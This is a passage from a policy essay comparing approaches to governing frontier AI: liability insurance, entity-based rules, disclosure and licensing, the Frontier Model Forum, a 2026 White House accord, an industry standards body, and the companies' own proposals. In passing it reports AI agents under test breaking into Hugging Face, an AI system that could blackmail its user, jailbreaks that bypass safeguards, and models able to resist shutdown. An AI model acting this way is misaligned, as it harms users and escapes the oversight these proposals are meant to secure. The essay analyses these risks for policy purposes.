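- It specializes in the industry, or is a mutual, meaning that the insured companies own it.
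- It has few competitors, because a rival could otherwise undercut it after it had paid for the safety work.
- The law makes companies liable regardless of fault. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by its industry's usual practice, so a monopoly insurer could limit its payouts by keeping that practice lax.

Frontier AI meets only the first condition on its own. Insurers also struggle with dangers they haven't thought of, as they did with terrorism before September 2001 and with business closures during the pandemic. Trout expects them to refuse meaningful cover for AI catastrophes unless the government intervenes. The proposed intervention would require a few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes. No developer could use its own insurer. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force existing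 insurers into a joint pool if they didn't. A mandate for $100 million of general cover would achieve very little, since insurers would exclude the catastrophes and the richest developers would insure themselves.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research. The proposal still complicates the argument that insurance can substitute for AI-specific law, because it would require a statute that names frontier developers and the risks they must cover.

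### Harm that money cannot undo

A developer wealthy enough to pay for a great deal of damage may still be unable to reverse it. Compensation doesn't bring back the dead, and if a foreign government steals an important algorithm or criminals copy a dangerous model, a court can't undo it. This argument is separate from the one about ability to pay, since money may repair a huge loss but not a much smaller one.

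Under general law, a court can award compensation for harm or grant an injunction to prevent it. California is seeking an injunction in its case against OpenAI. But someone has to know about the danger in time to ask for one.

The more serious objection is that the possibility of irreversible harm can justify stopping almost anything if no one estimates how likely that harm is. Bommasani and colleagues say that powerful AI could cause severe and potentially irreversible harm, but acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely it is. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If delaying a model postpones the discovery of a treatment by two years, some patients will die waiting for it.

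A defender of early rules can reply that light, temporary precautions need less evidence than burdensome, permanent ones. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, as Colorado's repeal of its AI act shows, but nobody can recall a model that criminals have copied. Bommasani and colleagues add that early decisions are hard to change later, citing the early internet as an example. That is a reason to think about safety early, but also a reason not to rush, since a badly designed rule could last as long as a badly designed technology. Irreversibility is therefore a convincing argument for light rules, but it becomes weaker as the rules get more burdensome, unless someone can show that the danger is reasonably likely.

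### Rules for companies instead of uses

Besides objecting to the cost of use-based rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan think the point of use is the wrong place to deal with frontier risks. A business that buys access to a model usually can't detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training, and couldn't fix it anyway. The business may even be the victim, since an AI system could blackmail its own user, and a rule requiring users to be careful would do little to help.

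Legislators would also have to predict which uses are dangerous, and a broad definition can cover far too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill to mean that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

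This argument is persuasive against use-based AI laws, but it doesn't show that general law fails. Negligence law isn't use-based either, and it applies to careless training as well as careless lending. If there are other reasons to create a new duty, the argument does establish that the developer should bear it, because only the developer can examine the model before it has any uses or change how it was trained.

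This supports the entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their example is a rule that covers any company spending more than $1 billion a year developing advanced, general-purpose AI. They compare banks with drug makers. A drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank.

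They think AI developers are more like banks, because a model's safety depends on the systems and people around it. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and an older, weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but someone who combined them could do more harm than with either alone. A rule about individual models could miss this risk.

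Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a law that requires a report for every new model has to define which of these changes create one. Under the Carnegie proposal, a developer would report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to greatly increase capability or add serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

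A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that evasion would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the spending threshold. They say that entity-based rules would still be necessary in that case but might not be enough, and admit that they have no very good answer for what those rules would miss.

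### From disclosure to prohibition

The mildest proposals for frontier rules would require developers to publish a document, and the strictest would allow prison sentences. The argument that a general-purpose model has no single use helps explain why they all target the developer. The other three arguments matter more for how strict the rules should be.

| Rule | What it requires of the developer | What a supporter needs to accept |
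|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its tests and precautions | Regulators lack information |
| Incident reporting | Tell the government about serious failures | Regulators lack information |
| Independent audit | Let outsiders check its claims | Regulators lack information, and developers have poor incentives, for example because they could not pay for a catastrophe |
| Power to block a release | Hold a model back if the government objects | The harm may be too large to pay for or impossible to undo |
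| Licensing | Obtain approval first | The same, and regulators can judge the risk well enough to approve a model |
| Prohibition | Never build the system | The harm may be impossible to undo, and no safeguard is good enough |

The case for disclosure and incident reporting, the core of SB 53, requires the fewest assumptions. Even someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can support them as a way of finding out how likely it is.

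An audit makes sense only if the developer's own account might be wrong or incomplete, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, argues that it might be. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI wants independent checks on whether developers meet government standards. Because no private market for such checks exists yet, it thinks the government will have to provide them at first.

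A power to block a release needs a stronger justification. If a model gives bad tax advice, its developer can compensate the customers, so an official doesn't need to approve or delay its release. The power is useful for harms that nobody could compensate or reverse. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 had much the same effect as blocking a release, and the administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI would replace these ad hoc measures with a defined procedure for the most serious cases. But even a well-designed power over releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved.

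Licensing makes it illegal to release a model until the government agrees, whereas a blocking power lets a developer release it unless the government objects. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe nuclear power as the strict end of the range, with a license for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators, but they don't endorse this for AI. The government's lack of information is the best reason for disclosure, but it is a problem for licensing, because an agency that can't see what developers know isn't in a good position to decide which models are safe. A sensible licensing system would therefore probably have to come after several years of reporting and audits, or begin with a large expert staff.

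The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, goes furthest. It has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

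Its definition of superintelligence is a problem. The summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It separately includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part covers systems that only equal human ability, though most people would understand superintelligence to mean something well beyond it. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That objection is hard to dismiss because the summary doesn't specify whose performance a system must match or on how many tasks.

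Some people who want strict regulation also oppose the ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. But he rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The sponsors propose to seek international agreements, but until other countries joined, the ban would reduce only the risk created by American developers.

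### Resilience as the neglected defense

All of these rules are meant to make developers or their models safer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the rules leave out the most neglected defense, society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report.

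They accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of its effects. They criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. They also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to test drugs faster.

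Kapoor and colleagues disagree with both sides of the dispute over regulation. They think institutions need serious reform, which gives little support to anyone who would simply leave AI to existing agencies. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which weakens the case for blocking releases, because holding back one company's model achieves less if people can soon get a similar one elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion about a world in which dangerous capabilities have spread. In that case, they would want massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

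The earlier example shows why companies are unlikely to make that investment themselves. Suppose that better-protected power grids and hospitals would cut the damage from a disaster from $1 trillion to $500 billion, but leave its annual probability at 0.1%. Society would save $500 million a year in expected losses, but the developer would save nothing because it would lose its entire $50 billion either way. The government would have to pay for the protection or make someone else pay.

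The lighter frontier rules are still needed alongside resilience. A hospital or a water company can prepare better if it knows what the newest models can do, and developers find that out first. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want more evidence about AI's progress and effects, which disclosure and incident reports could help supply. But much of the other work of building resilience, such as securing a water system or reforming clinical trials, wouldn't require a law about AI.

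## The Frontier Model Forum and self-regulation by the developers

General law and AI-specific statutes both put outsiders (judges, attorneys general or regulators) in charge of safety. A third position would leave most of the job to the developers, who would write the safety standards and arrange for someone to check their compliance, while the government supervised lightly or not at all.

### Why developers might write the rules

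Supporters of self-regulation and supporters of disclosure laws both start from the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone in government does. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that developers update their models almost weekly and doubts that a traditional regulator could keep up. Ball also co-wrote the Carnegie proposal for regulating companies instead of models.

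Some people distrust the government's motives as well as its speed. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues in Fortune that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator that the White House controls. The export-control order against Anthropic in June makes that worry easier to understand.

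Competitors also have a reason to want a common standard. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend an extra month testing a new model, at a cost of $50 million. If only one tests, it loses $200 million in sales to the other. Each company's testing also makes a public backlash against the industry less likely, which is worth $40 million to each of them.

| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
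|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Gains $30 million | Loses $210 million |
| Company doesn't test | Gains $240 million | No change |

Both companies are better off if both test than if neither does. But each makes $210 million more by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. A shared standard solves this problem only if someone would notice a company cheating and the cheating would then cost it more than $210 million in fines, lost customers or anything else. A promise with no penalty doesn't change the numbers in the table, though it may still work if executives take it seriously.

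### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. All six companies had seats on the board, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum's *Membership* page lists all six as current members, although its home page names only the four founders.

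The Forum is a small non-profit, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It has three mandates: to identify best practices and help develop standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on severe risks to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

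Much of the Forum's output is technical reports and shorter briefs on how to test models, set danger thresholds and choose safeguards. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research program paid for by the four founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. Its grants supported projects including the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research.

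In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to bypass its safeguards.
- Threats, such as a group that is trying to steal or tamper with a model.
- "Capabilities of concern", which include help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act autonomously.

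This is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. An intermediary also helps because, as Ball points out, competitors that exchange such information directly risk breaking antitrust law.

An agent that escaped from a test might well count as a capability of concern even though it may not be a reportable incident under SB 53, so the agreement could be broader than the statute in that respect. But the Forum's description of the agreement mentions no duty to warn a victim such as Hugging Face or to tell the public what the companies have learned.

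### Whether the Forum lobbies

The Forum doesn't appear to lobby. Lobbying is not among its mandates, and its annual report takes no position on any bill. Its member companies lobby separately, though, and each has one representative on the Forum's board. At least four of the six representatives have jobs close to lobbying, in policy, public affairs or global affairs. The founders planned an advisory board to help guide the Forum's priorities, but the annual report doesn't mention one.

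The Forum can influence what the law requires without supporting or opposing a bill. SB 53 lets a large developer choose the thresholds in its safety framework for treating a model as dangerous. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum is well placed to say what that consensus is. In May 2025, for example, it published a brief on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A developer could cite that brief in its framework.

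The same reports could matter in a negligence case, because they help define the industry's usual practice. They may also influence official standards. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to develop best practice with industry that could later inform formal technical standards.

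Developers have a legitimate role in defining good practice, because someone has to work out how to test whether a model can provide dangerous biological information, and a legislature can't. But a company that helps define good practice also helps set the standard by which a court or regulator may later judge it.

### The White House accord

Self-regulation became federal policy on 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in. President Trump signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

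Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord after pitching the idea at a state dinner (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four steps that each company promised to take. The accord originally set no dates for these steps, but the companies agreed to a first set of deadlines in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

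| Step | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
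| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first step covers training as well as deployment and specifically includes unintended hacking, so it is aimed at the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. The reporting statutes cover such failures poorly.

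The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, not to the public.

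The accord also lacks a penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration has since set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. It started work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it is unknown what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed the December or January deadlines.

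General law may provide some enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, so a company that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned would be taking a real legal risk. But most of the accord's promises are too vague for this to help much. For example, it would be difficult to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". When Trump listed agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

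Supporters can fairly describe the accord as a first step, as Zuckerberg did, and its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it in many ways a positive step for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

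The best evidence comes from eight earlier voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures.

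OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over 50%.

A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Security teams have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses, and the study could credit only what a company had made public. The results do show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word, and a rival in the testing example would have the same difficulty. An external auditor could help by inspecting confidential defenses and reporting only whether they are adequate, but would need a standard of adequacy that the company hadn't written for itself.

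The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favors strict regulation, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D-. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which includes companies' plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The grades reflect the panel's view of good practice, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

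Both assessments date from 2025, before the accord. Duball describes a New York Times report, published as the companies signed it, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI knew enough to worry but had no power to make the company act. The accord's internal team and board committee are sensible responses to that problem if they are independent enough to delay a product that executives want to release.

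Companies continue to make new promises. In December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. The principles commit the developers to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse says it isn't clear whether they are binding. They are also much harder to assess than a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date.

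### The Standards Authority and FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body that would write standards for the whole frontier industry. They would pattern it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates American brokers. The idea grew out of a July 2026 essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a federally backed body to test models before release.

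The companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They then decided to proceed without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of late September, they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has explained what enforcement powers it would have.

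If it works, it could fix one of the accord's weaknesses by giving auditors an external standard. But the accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, possibly before there is an Authority to certify any.

FINRA is also private and funded by the industry, but its power comes from Congress. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members, and a firm it expels generally can't continue as a broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

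| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary |
| Government supervision | SEC approves most rules and reviews punishments | None |
| Access to records | Members must provide records and testimony | Depends on what members agree to |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |

Government supervision also limits what FINRA can do to its members. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held at a preliminary stage that FINRA could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review. Congress therefore couldn't give an AI standards body the power to ban developers without similar review.

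A voluntary body can still have power over developers. Members could sign contracts that let it inspect and fine them, and a court could enforce those contracts. Large customers or insurers might refuse to deal with a developer that lacked its certificate, and losing enough customers could easily cost a company more than the $210 million in the example. But a member that disliked a decision might be able to leave, and the contracts wouldn't bind a company that never joined.

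Not every large developer wants to join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the members would have to decide whether to keep a costly standard that one of their main rivals ignored. Agreeing to shut Meta out of the market would be legally risky, because a boycott by competitors can violate antitrust law. FINRA can exclude firms with much less risk because the SEC supervises it under a statute.

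### Conflicts of interest and smaller firms

A body that depends on the largest developers for money may hesitate to fail their models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy experts compare this arrangement to credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the conflict of interest damaged public trust in the ratings.

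FINRA reduces the problem by having more public members than industry members on its board, but the Council's experts report concerns that the public members' interests can shift over time. They suggest that companies help pay for shared testing equipment, while only people outside the industry pay for defining what counts as safe. That looks like a good compromise. Hassabis is probably right that testing needs a large budget and that most of it will have to come from industry, but writing a standard costs far less than buying the computing power to apply it.

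The Council's experts raise two further problems that independence alone wouldn't solve. Outside evaluators currently see a model only if its developer lets them, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. The espionage risk is a reason to give the government some role even if companies write the standards, since FINRA has never had to protect anything comparable.

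Smaller developers object for a different reason. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect.

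Cohere competes with these companies and so has an interest in the outcome, but its concern is reasonable. A standard could require tests that only a very rich company can afford, or require developers to monitor how people use their models, which Ball notes is often infeasible when a model is openly released. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies with the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which keeps out most of the companies that might object. One answer is to apply the expensive standards only to the largest developers, as the state statutes do. Small companies would then have little to fear unless customers began to demand the same certificate from everyone.

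Other critics reject self-regulation altogether. PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation* reports that several campaign groups responded to the 2023 commitments by pointing out that companies had made ethical promises while cutting their ethics teams and ignoring internal warnings. The groups wanted the government to enforce existing law and make companies prove that their products were not harmful. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly said of the 2026 accord that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

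### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball proposes a voluntary certification system that gives frontier developers a legal incentive to join. The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certified developers would have to meet a "heightened standard of care" and in return would be protected from tort suits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Tort law is the part of general law that lets victims of negligence and similar wrongs sue for compensation.

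If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the fraudster, but not the developer. The protection wouldn't extend to civil rights or consumer protection law. It also wouldn't appear to cover the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI was testing the agents itself and no user misused them.

Several private bodies could compete, each with its own technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks this would show which approach works best, whereas a single regulator might be stuck with a bad approach. But competition also means developers may choose the most lenient certifier, much as bond issuers could shop for a favorable rating. Ball includes safeguards against this, and an important one would be the government's power to decide which bodies may operate.

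The proposal depends on general law, because legal protection is valuable only to a company that expects to be liable without it. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what users do, few developers will accept a demanding standard in exchange for protection. Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. This suggests that it would welcome some protection, but nobody yet knows how much that protection would be worth.

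The incentive to seek certification is weakest for catastrophes. The developer in the earlier example is worth $50 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, assumed here to come from misuse. Its own expected loss from such a disaster is only $50 million a year, so protection from the resulting suits is worth at most that much to it. If certification required the $200 million safeguard, the developer would save money by staying out, even though the safeguard is worth $500 million a year to society. Certification might still be attractive if it also brought customers or protected the company from many smaller claims. Otherwise, a government that wanted the safeguard would have to require it.

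## What AI companies, trade associations and campaign groups ask for

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have asked the federal government to oversee frontier models. Meta would let the government see its models early but opposes any policy that would delay a release. Besides publishing policy papers, these companies lobby and pay dues to trade associations, and some of their executives give money to political committees. This lobbying and spending doesn't always support the rules proposed in the papers.

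### Five companies' proposals

Three of the companies published plans for federal law in June 2026: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) on 10 June, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Microsoft's most detailed plan is *Governing AI*, by its president, Smith (2023). Meta has no comparable plan, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out its position in an essay in August 2026. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the statements of all five companies.

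OpenAI proposes assigning testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Google proposes creating a private body under government supervision, which it calls a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO).

| Company | Who tests a model | Who could block a release | Audits | Incident reports | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | A federal agency, with several options for limiting its power | Evaluator publishes a review of the developer's risk report | To the agency within 15 days | Displace it only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's plan, and then narrowly |
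| OpenAI | CAISI, before public release | Only the developer | Yearly, by an independent third party | Serious incidents with deployed models; since September, also break-ins during testing | States act until Congress does; Congress then displaces their laws on the same risks |
| Google | The developer, which attests that it followed its own safety framework | Not specified | Yearly check of procedures, with a confidential report | A common national framework, with no stated deadline | Federal government leads on national security; no explicit request for preemption |
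| Microsoft (2023) | The developer, with outside testing tied to a license | A federal licensing agency | No separate audits; yearly transparency reports | Advance notice of large training runs | A new federal agency |
| Meta | The developer, while the government examines partly trained models | Only the developer | None in the essay; an auditor under the White House accord | Cooperation with law enforcement | Cooperation with the federal government; no discussion of the states |

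Most of these companies combine the two positions in the wider dispute, relying on existing law for some AI systems and new regulation for others. Google argues that whatever is illegal without AI is illegal with it. It wants existing law to govern everyday products such as chatbots and the new regulatory body to cover only frontier models. Microsoft took a similar position in 2023, favoring existing law for most applications and a new agency for the most powerful models (Kahn, 2023, in *Microsoft*).

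Google makes exceptions, though, for some AI-specific laws covering everyday products. It wants Congress to require disclaimers telling children that a chatbot isn't sentient, and to require AI services to mark what they generate with watermarks "like SynthID", Google's own technology.

### Who could stop a release

OpenAI wants to make CAISI evaluations mandatory for the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon and recommended a stronger filter, the developer could still release the model without it, as long as the developer published the finding and explained its response. Doing so would risk the developer's reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability.

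The blueprint would also set a legal deadline for CAISI's evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from an agency that stalls, but it would also let Congress end the testing by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI does ask Congress to build up CAISI before making the evaluations mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, finds that OpenAI specifies preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the blueprint depends on.

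Anthropic wants the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases. It offers a range of options instead of a single design. In the main one, an agency could act if it found any of four failures:

- The developer hadn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

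The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Anthropic's written framework is more cautious than Constantin (2026) suggests in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, which describes the plan as a Federal Aviation Administration for AI that can block a release outright. Under the tightest limits Congress could set on the agency's power, the agency could do nothing about a model its own scientists thought was dangerous if the developer and the evaluator both disagreed. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might look for a lenient one, and suggests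 that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in the most serious cases.

OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's position. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them. Anthropic has moved further too. Pielemeier and colleagues describe an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the same month. The essay proposes an international standards body that could control pauses, and an arms-control treaty with China to slow AI's self-improvement.

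In June, the government restricted two models without any statute on frontier AI, which weakens the case for a purely advisory CAISI. With a defined procedure, companies would at least know what evidence counts and how to appeal. The procedure would replace the improvised measures only if Congress also limited the use of export controls to restrict models, a limit Anthropic's framework does not specifically request.

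### Google's private regulator

Google's proposed FARO would be a private, industry-funded body overseen by a federal agency, with independent directors and company representatives on its board. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards. An auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence.

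These audits would at first have the same weakness as those in the White House accord, because they would measure a company against a document it wrote itself. Google proposes replacing them with audits against common standards once those exist. But the public might learn very little from either kind of audit. Anthropic, by contrast, wants evaluators to publish their reviews and say where they disagreed with the developer.

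It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google compares the FARO to private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), a summary by Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary". Perhaps they would be voluntary at first and binding later. Google's examples don't settle the question, because nearly every brokerage has to belong to one of them, FINRA, while doctors can practice without joining another, the American Medical Association.

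### Microsoft's license and Meta's refusal

Microsoft's 2023 proposal was the strictest of the five. A new agency would license the data centers used to train powerful models, and the models themselves before deployment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted the agency to know about a model's testing before its deployment, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that went wrong. In Senate testimony that September, Smith (2023) called a bipartisan framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley "a strong and positive step".

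Smith's recent comments are milder. In July 2026 he told Fortune that frontier models need assessment before release. He said the government was right to act on an urgent security risk but had only one tool, export controls. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, quotes him calling the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Smith wanted the government to have enough power to do what was necessary without being heavy-handed, but he did not ask for a license in the remarks Nolan reports. He seems to see less need for law on child safety and the future of work. Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*, reports his view that companies don't need laws to do the right thing on these subjects.

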